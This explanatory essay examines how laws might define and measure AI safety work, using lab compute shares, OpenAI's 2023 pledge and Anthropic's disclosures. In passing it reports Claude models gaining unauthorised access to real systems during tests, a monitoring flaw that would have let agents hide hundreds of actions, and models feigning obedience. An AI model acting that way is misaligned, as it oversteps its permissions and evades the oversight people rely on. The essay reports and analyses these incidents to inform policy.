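# What Counts as AI Safety Work in Law, and How to Keep the Definition from Being Gamed

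## What would a legal definition of safety work be used for?

AI safety work aims to reduce the harm that AI systems may cause. It includes studying why a model behaves as it does, testing for dangerous abilities before release, and building filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Leading AI companies already do this work, but they decide how much to do. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed taking some of that choice away. Their proposals include a legal minimum for safety spending, publication of what companies spend, a tax credit for part of the cost, and legal limits on work that makes AI more powerful, with an exemption for safety research. Each proposal needs a rule for deciding which of a company's activities count as safety work.

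Such a rule is hard to write because much of what these companies do is mixed activity, meaning it is both safety work and capability work. Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted, and also makes it a better product. The effect of a law depends heavily on whether its drafters classify mixed activity as safety work or capability work.

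### What a frontier lab does and what it spends

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Work on a large language model has four stages, and labs often return to earlier ones. In pre-training, engineers run an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts well what comes next in the data. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, staff train it to do so by giving it examples of good answers, then having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that people or automatic graders score highly. In evaluation, employees and outside testers measure what the model can do, including whether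 it could help an attacker or mislead its operators. In deployment, the lab makes the model available to customers. The computation used to produce each answer is called inference. A lab may also run smaller models, called classifiers, alongside the main one to catch misuse.

The stage of development at which work happens is a poor guide to its purpose. A single post-training run may teach a model both to write working code and to refuse requests for nerve-agent instructions. A test of a model's hacking skill is equally useful for deciding whether the model is safe to release and for trying to raise its score.

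A lab spends its money on staff, on outside services (data suppliers, contractors who grade answers, security testers) and on compute, the use of AI chips, which companies can measure in chip-hours. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it can use for research, building models, serving paying customers or meeting its own staff's needs. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, and only the company's own records can show how it was used.

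Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example with 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for research that does not advance capability (including safety research), 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 19 percent for serving customers, with most of the rest idle. Both splits are illustrative. Gan also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was for something other than serving paying customers.

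In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab, the safety share depends heavily on the definition, even if everyone agrees on how many chip-hours each activity used. The safety share is qualifying activity divided by a stated total. If only safety research counts, the share is 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of research compute. If the classifiers also count, it is 8 percent of all compute, or 11 percent of research and classifier compute combined.

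### When the measure becomes the target

A government that wants more safety work will naturally look for a number to target, and the safety share is the obvious choice. Such a target would be subject to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The law is now usually stated more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

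When little depends on the number, a lab that records a lot of safety spending probably does a lot of safety work, because it gains little from raising the number without doing more work. Once a legal duty or a payment depends on the number, the lab looks for the easiest way to raise it. It can relabel existing spending as safety spending with almost no effort and without changing the work. This doesn't require lying, because post-training and fixing bugs do reduce some harms, and a competent lawyer could defend either as safety work. The choice of unit also affects what labs do. If the law counts chip-hours, a team can double its figure by running the same test twice as often, while a researcher who finds a flaw with pencil and paper adds nothing to it.

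Monitoring chips would not settle whether work counts as safety research. Gan, summarising earlier work on monitoring, notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and cloud providers can tell training from inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Genuine safety research can also raise capability, an effect known as capability spillover, so even an honest record does not divide cleanly into safety and capability work.

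### Four uses, two kinds of error

Regulators applying any definition of safety work will accept some activity that does little for safety and reject some that does a great deal. Drafters can trade one error against the other by making the definition broader or narrower. The right balance depends on the legal consequences of qualifying as safety work.

A spending floor is a legal minimum for the safety share. Suppose the law requires 25 percent of compute, and Gan's lab starts with its 5 percent. If regulators accept 20 points of existing product work, the lab complies without changing how it uses its compute, and the only change is that the public now believes a quarter of that compute goes to safety. If regulators wrongly reject 2 of the 5 genuine points, the lab has to find 22 points of accepted work instead of 20. That costs it money, and it may drop the rejected research, which would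 be a loss if that research was the most original it had. But the floor still greatly increases the lab's safety work. False acceptance is therefore the worse mistake, until the definition becomes so narrow that a lab can't find enough worthwhile projects to fill the quota and pads it with bad ones.

Gan's model gives some reason to worry more about the definition than about the exact percentage. In the model, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, provided that safety work does not also advance capability. Spillovers from safety work to capability matter more, because they change how much is given up under the rule. In the main scenario, diverting extra compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, assuming the compute really goes to safety research.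 These probabilities are inputs and outputs of a stylised model of a single lab, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

A disclosure rule would require companies to report a figure for safety work but would not set a quota. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires frontier developers to publish a good deal about safety. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, which cover safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers. None of them is a spending figure. Larsen and Dean would add one, a regular breakdown of compute that an independent auditor checks. If the definition excludes some of a company's real safety work, the company can still describe that work elsewhere in the same document. But a reader who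 suspects that a single total includes product work cannot subtract it. False acceptance therefore does more damage here as well, though publishing the components is an easy remedy, because anyone who thinks that classifiers should not count can then subtract them.

With a tax credit, the state refunds part of what a company spends on qualifying activity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a rate of 25 percent. False acceptance would cost public money, and the sums could grow quickly because capability budgets are much larger than safety budgets. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research takes sixteen times as much compute as other research. If a sixteenth of it passed as safety work, a credit for research compute would cost twice as much and buy no additional safety. False rejection also does harm, perhaps more than under a floor, because companies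 don't have to do research that fails to qualify and will drop projects that made sense only with the refund. For the large labs, paying wrongly is probably still the worse error, though it is also easier to correct, since a tax authority can reopen a return and recover the money.

Mistakes cannot be repaired in this way when the definition marks out an exemption. Suppose a law caps the compute that a lab may spend on capability research but exempts safety research. Every chip-hour wrongly accepted as safety work is then an extra chip-hour of capability research, and an audit two years later cannot reverse an advance in capability. After reallocation, Larsen and Dean's example lab spends 19 percent of its compute on capability research and 11 percent on other research. If 5 of those 11 percentage points were mislabeled capability work, the lab would be doing about a quarter more capability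 research than it disclosed.

Rejecting real safety work also does more harm under a cap than elsewhere. Research that doesn't qualify counts toward the limit and competes with capability work for scarce chips, and a lab that must cut something has commercial reasons to cut the safety project. That would defeat part of the cap's purpose, since one argument for slowing down, which Gan attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is that the time gained should go to safety research. Both errors do serious harm, but false acceptance is worse because it cannot be undone.

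Some plans depend more on defining risky research than on defining safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting a threshold at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Past that threshold, government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into either making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Selling today's models more widely would count as a good use of resources under this plan, so officials would have less need to decide whether work outside the riskiest research counts as safety.

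Legislators borrow definitions from one another's statutes, which is risky in this field. A broad definition of safety work does little harm in a law that only requires companies to publish itemised figures, but the same definition in an exemption would free most post-training from the cap.

### Floors and pledges since 2023

Of the commitments companies have made, OpenAI's best shows what happens without a definition. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could steer AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

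OpenAI thereby specified a fraction, a stock of compute, a term and a problem to solve, which was getting such systems to follow human intent. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. It gave no yearly schedule, method of counting or list of qualifying activities, and it did not commit to reporting anything. The stock of compute was also fixed, so a lab whose compute later grew tenfold could keep a promise of this form with 2 percent of the larger total. The central project was a clear example of a mixed activity, because OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and a machine that can do research at that level is a large advance in capability, whatever subject it works on.

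OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. His half-dozen sources described an ordinary budget that the company reassessed each quarter, and said executives routinely turned down requests for extra chips between budget meetings. One source told him nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

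Kahn's sources spoke anonymously and only about one team's experience, and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and the sources disagreed only about when the trouble had begun. It seems well supported that the team got far less than 20 percent. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it had promised the compute to a problem rather than to that team, had said it expected many teams to contribute, and had given itself until July 2027.

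The wording of the commitment then became broader. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment of 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". That phrase was already broader than the original wording. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would honour the commitment over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He added that it had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Chief executive Sam Altman repeated this on 1 August 2024 in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, saying that at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" would go to "safety efforts across the entire company".

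Over thirteen months the percentage stayed the same, but the qualifying activity widened from the alignment of superintelligence to safety efforts of any kind, and Altman's version omitted the words "secured to date". Work on the safety of ChatGPT, which the announcement had distinguished from the new team's task, would count under the later wording. Outsiders could not tell from these statements whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

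In late October 2023, three months after OpenAI's announcement and a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others released a paper calling on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". *Science* published it the following year. Mukherjee's *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* reported that the group included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate, and that some companies objected to such regulation, citing compliance costs and disproportionate liability.

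In the summary by VentureBeat, the authors wanted safety funding "comparable" to funding for capabilities, which a third is not if the other two thirds go to capability work. They also named the research they had in mind:

- oversight and honesty, since more capable systems can better exploit weak supervision
- robustness, meaning predictable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings
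- evaluations that detect hazardous capabilities earlier
- failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory, such as a model that feigns obedience

This list of subjects is sensible, but it would leave loopholes if used as a legal test. Better evaluations of hazardous capabilities bring in few customers, but every customer wants robustness, so a lab could count a large amount of ordinary product engineering under that heading. "Ethical use" widens the category further. The paper is an appeal rather than a draft statute, and several of its other demands don't require counting safety spending: licensing, incident reports, access for regulators before deployment, and legal liability for foreseeable harm.

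Their choice of denominator matters as much as the fraction. A share of the research budget doesn't count spending on customers, so a lab can meet it in two different ways. If spending is proportional to compute, Gan's lab starts with 5 points of safety research out of 55 points of research, or about 9 percent. It could reach a third by moving about 13 points from capability research to safety. Or it could keep capability research at 50 points and move 20 points from customers to safety, which brings safety to 25 out of 75. In Gan's model, only the first option delays new capabilities.

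California may be the first place to try setting a legal floor for safety research. In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and submit to independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, by the San Francisco radio station KALW. KALW gave no percentage and no definition of safety research, and no text of the bill appears to be public as of mid-November 2026. It is also unclear whether Becker has formally introduced the bill, because KALW describes it as forthcoming in the headline and as introduced in the article.

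Becker was holding a two-day forum with AI experts at the time to learn what safety research is under way and where the gaps are, so the definition may well still be open. "A percentage of their research" could refer to money, staff, compute or projects. The percentage would depend on which is measured, because some safety research needs scarce specialists and few chips, while other kinds need many chips and few specialists. The bill would also use the same definition to set a minimum and to require disclosure, and only the minimum requires the definition to be strict.

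Time is short for a measure of this kind. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, unless two thirds of the legislature vote for an urgency clause. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore not normally take effect until 2028. The verification clause could build on California's existing legislation on AI auditors, though no law there yet requires a lab to hire one.

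The most recent number comes from a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), published on 19 November, calls for companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining results from many tests into one score. The record in November 2026 was 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Companies may accept a commitment like this more readily than an immediate minimum, because it takes effect only if their models improve.

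ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear power, where by the post's account safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, and picks the midpoint. The 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, at 700 billion dollars. For the most damaging AI attack so far ptd chooses, with some hesitation, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost 3 to 6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. Five points on the index used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete, and ptd assumes that each such step also doubles the danger. Chernobyl's damage is between 117 and 233 times that of the hack, which is roughly seven to eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Added to 169, that gives a level between 203 and 208.

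ptd calls the step from task length to danger "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the rest of the chain is no stronger, with a single event at each end. ptd also thinks the demand too small. One forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210 points, and other plans would by then hold research compute below 20 percent of the total. The case for 25 percent is that companies might actually accept it, and that it would set a precedent for a more demanding pause later.

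The nuclear comparison has further weaknesses as a model for legislation. The 20 to 30 percent is a share of the cost of building a plant, whereas compute is a running expense that a lab can redirect from week to week. The percentage is also the resulting cost of features that nuclear regulators require, such as containment and emergency cooling, rather than a quota that regulators set.

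## How much safety work do labs report now?

A demand that a lab devote a quarter of its compute to safety is hard to judge without knowing how much it already devotes. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July. For other companies and longer periods, outsiders have to work from publications, financial accounts and headcounts, which measure different things and produce different estimates.

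### Counting publications

Publications are the easiest output to count because labs post them online with titles and dates. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected every publication on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of papers. The collection contains 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023.

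Finke gave only the papers' titles to a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, and asked how likely each paper was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. A paper counted as safety work if the model rated the probability of safety above one half. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share of its output changed over time.

Finke wrote that, among people concerned with AI safety, Anthropic has a reputation for doing the most safety work, with DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it. The study's curves, which give no single percentage for any company, did not match that order. OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke thought that a newcomer judging by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally, and that Anthropic's reputation dated mostly from 2023. Anthropic's decline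 is better supported than any ranking, because the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap even at the fairly lenient 90 percent level, as Finke noted in a version posted to a forum.

Even the fall may not mean that Anthropic did less safety work. Finke suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might have started publishing more. A reader noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. That omission could matter a lot in a sample of only 86 posts. If half of them were about safety, adding 20 missing safety posts would raise the share from 50 to 59 percent.

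Finke's main caveat was that the method counts every publication equally, although a front-page blog post and an entry in an index of papers may represent very different amounts of work. Weighting papers by their number of authors would help, but it would not correct for the research that labs keep secret. Readers argued that labs publish little of their research on making language models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, safety's share of publications overstates its share of language model research. DeepMind's figure is also biased the other way, because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share.

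### A definition written for counting

Finke left the meaning of "safety" to the language model. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote down a definition because AI safety has no authoritative journal or standard category to determine what belongs in the field. ETO counts a paper if its main subject is making AI systems carry out their "intended functions" well, and with as few harmful side effects as possible, when people use them outside the laboratory. A paper about something else does not qualify just because it includes a short impact assessment.

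The definition ordinarily includes research on:

- robustness to unusual, noisy or hostile inputs
- explaining how AI systems reach their outputs
- alignment with human values and intentions, and specifying goals correctly
- unwanted bias
- monitoring and control
- testing and evaluation in the setting where people will use the system
- user training, developer practices and the design of human-computer interaction

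ETO leaves out general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, even though more accurate systems are often safer. It also leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, surveys of the field, research agendas, and the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as detecting computer intrusions. Papers that justify their work by higher benchmark scores are less likely to qualify, and papers whose subject is unclear do not qualify.

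The definition depends on a system's "intended functions", but developers often don't state what they intend. ETO therefore assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that they don't want a system to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. The designers of a self-driving car don't intend it to kill people, and the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm don't intend it to discriminate illegally. Research that prevents either outcome therefore counts as safety research, and nobody has to prove what a particular company intended.

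This works well for a car, which has a narrow purpose. But a general-purpose chatbot is supposed to do almost anything a customer legitimately asks, so research that makes it follow instructions more reliably also helps it perform its intended function. ETO's exclusion of general accuracy improvements suggests that such research shouldn't count as safety work. ETO's annotators can use their judgement in these cases, and a few mistakes do little damage to the statistics. A company with a tax credit or a quota at stake would argue every time for counting the research as safety work.

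The definition also counts side effects only if they result directly from a deployed system's actions, so it would exclude a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments. It would also exclude most research on public policy.

Because ETO could not have people read every paper, staff at its parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, labelled a sample. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to reproduce their decisions, and kept the rules whose flags were correct at least 74 percent of the time. It trained a classifier on the labels those rules produced and ran it on all the English-language AI papers in its database. ETO tells users to treat the results as estimates.

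By this method, safety made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, of which 5 percent, or about 8,600, were on safety. China's share was 1 percent. The annual number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The definition includes bias and ordinary reliability, so a count limited to catastrophic risks would give a lower share.

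These percentages are weak evidence about frontier labs. Google and Microsoft were among the largest contributors, but OpenAI did not appear as a major one. Much of the research also predates ChatGPT, and as Semafor noted, big technology companies have published less since its release.

### Counting money

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must release before it sells shares to the public. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

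Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks that sum down. At most $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went on serving paying customers. Free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, accounted for an estimated $640 million at most. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Gan's figure of at least 73 percent covers everything except the 27 percent for paying customers. It includes free users, internal use, and both safety and capability research. The corresponding figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent. Neither figure measures capability research alone. Both may need updating, since Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) describes a longer version of the prospectus with revenue for the first nine months of the year.

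The three main costs in the accounts are the cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, none of them specific to safety. An interpretability experiment would fall under research and development, along with training the next model. The cost of running a classifier that screens paying customers' requests probably falls under the cost of revenue, because the screening is part of serving them. Anyone adding up safety spending would have to separate it out from at least two of these totals.

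Anthropic may not have a breakdown ready to publish. According to Gan, the company states in its prospectus that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware reports that it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Gan took the company's overall spending from the prospectus and the safety share from Anthropic's separate September 2026 estimate.

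OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but confidentially, so outsiders cannot compare its accounts. Outsiders can estimate in broad terms how it and its competitors use compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference. Safety research would be spread across those categories.

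The broad estimates do show how unstable research compute is as a denominator. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a lab made the same shift while keeping safety research at 3 percent of its total compute, safety's share of research compute would rise from 4 to 6 percent. The increase would come entirely from the lab using a larger share of its compute to serve customers.

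### Anthropic's estimate for one week

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate of how much safety work it does, along with figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the sample ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, and Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety.

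Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Because of this strict rule, Anthropic calls the 6 percent conservative. How conservative it is depends on the amount of mixed work. If such work took another 10 percent of research compute, counting it as safety would raise the share to 16 percent with no change in the work itself. The rule also leaves a gap, because a project that serves both purposes but leans slightly toward safety could presumably count entirely as safety work.

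The safety share of research carried out by AI itself was 12 percent, twice the overall figure. One possible reason is that large training runs, which need enormous amounts of compute and mostly count as capability work, make up less of that total. According to Infobae, Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models.

A single week is a poor sample because training runs start and stop. If a run using a third of research compute had been idle that week, the same safety work would have made up 9 percent of the compute used instead of 6. The week also came before the changes that Anthropic described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which followed its disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The share in September could easily have been different.

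Gan points out that the labels are only a best effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable figures regularly but acknowledges that no standard method exists. Two labs doing the same work could therefore report 6 and 16 percent.

### One lab, several safety shares

Anthropic has published enough for a rough comparison between units, although the figures come from different periods.

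| What is counted | Safety share at Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research carried out by AI | about 12% | company estimate, one week in July 2026 |
| Compute for all AI research and development | about 6% | same estimate |
| All compute | about 4% | 6% of the 66 to 73% of compute spending that did not go on customers |
| Revenue | about 2% | same calculation in dollars, safety research compute only |
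| Publications | falling, no percentage given | 86 blog posts, 2021 to 2025 |
| Staff | no share available from total headcount | about 5,300 employees, end of September 2026 |

The 4 percent figure comes from applying the July estimate to spending in the first half of the year, assuming that a chip-hour of safety research costs about as much as any other. It is close to the share of non-capability research in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab. It amounts to between $350 million and $400 million over six months, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion. Salaries would add to that amount, as would the classifiers that screen customers' requests if the definition included them.

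Counting salaries could change the safety share considerably, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of measuring by compute, according to Business Today. The share of staff working on safety may therefore be well above the share of compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total headcount of 5,300, taken from the prospectus, but not the number who work on safety. If 6 percent did, that would be about 320 people, and they would make up a larger share of the research staff, since the total includes employees who do no research. Any count would also need a rule for an engineer who spends half the week on post-training and half on testing the result for dangerous abilities.

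Which compute a law counts would largely determine how demanding its minimum is. If a law required 25 percent of the compute for research carried out by AI to go to safety, Anthropic would have to roughly double its safety share. The share would have to rise about fourfold if the law counted all research compute, and about sixfold if it counted all compute.

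## Which lab activities are safety work?

A lab's safety share can depend as much on which activities it counts as on which total it uses. Many activities reduce harm but also attract customers, protect trade secrets or satisfy a law, so a lab would do some of them even if it didn't care about the harm. Under a spending floor, counting product work as safety is a worse mistake than leaving out some safety work, so an activity should count in full only if the lab gains little else from it.

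### Studying and testing models

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it produces its outputs, which can reveal things the model's answers leave out. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic began using interpretability methods to investigate, among other things, whether the models had realised the systems were real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related technique that the company uses as a safeguard, in which detectors read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

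Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also helps engineers repair faulty training runs. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from within the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists monitoring and debugging training runs among the main aims of one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire. Catching a bug early can save weeks of computing, whether or not the bug is dangerous. But few customers pay for interpretability, and a lab could probably build a competitive model with much less of it. Interpretability research should therefore count as safety work, but using its tools to debug a product is ordinary engineering.

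To test a model for dangerous capabilities, staff give it tasks that stand in for steps in a real attack, such as finding a flaw in software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses the results. Developers decide in advance what score would suggest that the model could enable severe harm. They add special safeguards if the model scores higher, and can argue that it needs none if it scores lower.

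Capability researchers can use the same scores, and the tests themselves carry risks. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times, often with the model's safeguards reduced. Its July incidents happened in such tests. A test should therefore count as safety work when its result is used in a decision about release or safeguards, and the cost of containing the test should count too. Running the same test every night to see whether the next model's score has gone up should not count.

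Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For several months, the testers had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the much greater effort attackers may put in. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards.

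Whether testing a model counts as safety work depends on what the testers are looking for. Software companies have long paid people to try to break their products before customers do, and an AI lab avoids embarrassment by doing the same. A tester who tries to extract instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot is doing safety work, but one who checks whether its Portuguese sounds natural is not, even if both have the same job title.

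### Guarding models in use

Anthropic runs real-time misuse classifiers on its generally available models. They screen both requests and answers, and stop customers from writing malware, for example. They arguably count as safety work because they directly prevent serious harm and don't benefit honest customers, whose requests they occasionally refuse by mistake. But a lab may be unable to release a powerful model without them, which makes them part of the cost of selling it. That cost also rises with sales. If the number of requests doubles, so does the compute for screening them, even though the classifier is no better. Building and improving a classifier should count as safety work, and the lab should separately report the cost of running it.

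Labs also need to monitor the AI agents they use themselves. At OpenAI, detectors scan the agents' internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a critical alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

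OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. A company spokesperson said it would not pass the cost on directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Monitoring is a strong candidate for safety work because it reduces harm and adds almost nothing to the product.

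Counting monitoring as safety work, though, would let a lab raise its safety share by doing more capability research. Suppose that 30 of the 50 points of compute that Gan's hypothetical lab puts into capability research are inference that needs monitoring. The monitoring adds 6 points, and counting it raises the safety share from 5 to about 10 percent of all compute. If the lab then doubles the monitored work, the share rises to about 12 percent. A law could avoid this by requiring labs to report monitoring separately and excluding it from any minimum for safety research.

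The amount of monitoring is also a poor measure of its quality. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

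Information security is harder to divide. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without any of the lab's safeguards. Good security prevents that and can also keep the lab's own models from escaping. But a lab would also protect its weights because they are its most valuable trade secret, and every bank and hospital pays for security too. Anthropic says that in 2026 it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Protecting weights matters for AI safety and protecting customer data matters mostly for privacy, but one team probably did both with the same tools. Containing models and protecting weights should count as safety work, while securing office networks and customer databases should not. Tools used for both will need an agreed split.

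In content moderation, staff and automatic filters enforce rules about what users may produce, such as bans on sexual images of real people, and close the accounts of users who break them. The argument for counting this as safety work is that it addresses harms that happen to identifiable people every day, whereas some frontier safety research concerns harms that have never occurred. But advertisers, app stores and business customers demand moderation, and many laws require it. A lab could fill much of a safety quota with moderation it already has reason to do, and leave its research unchanged. A law about severe harm should therefore exclude moderation, though a disclosure law could include it under its own heading.

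### Compliance and outside researchers

A safety test is just as useful when a law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the company's older voluntary framework, which in places goes beyond what the law requires. Both the law and company policy can therefore require the same test of a model's hacking ability.

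*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines nine practices that regulators might require of frontier developers, including evaluations, protection of model weights, measures against misuse and research on the risks of AI. If the definition of safety work excluded everything the law required, each new requirement would reduce the work that counted, and the labs with the most requirements could appear to do the least. Regulators should judge a required test as they would a voluntary one and exclude only the legal advice, filings and paperwork. A tax credit may need a stricter rule, since the state gains nothing by paying for work that a company must do anyway.

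Grants to outside researchers are easier to check, because the money leaves the company. Anthropic has launched a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. That is a little over 1 percent of what its safety research compute probably cost in the first half of 2026. Grants improve a company's reputation, but they also pay for people who can publish unwelcome results. They should count as safety work if the recipients control their methods and conclusions. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research, another of the company's four assessors, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

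Anthropic has also offered Claude free to 10,000 scientists. This may help science and may win customers later, but it has no particular connection with safety.

### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback began as alignment research and became the step that made chatbots good enough to sell. A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. If someone types a question, it may respond with four more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so engineers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The usual method has four steps:

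1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the better ones.
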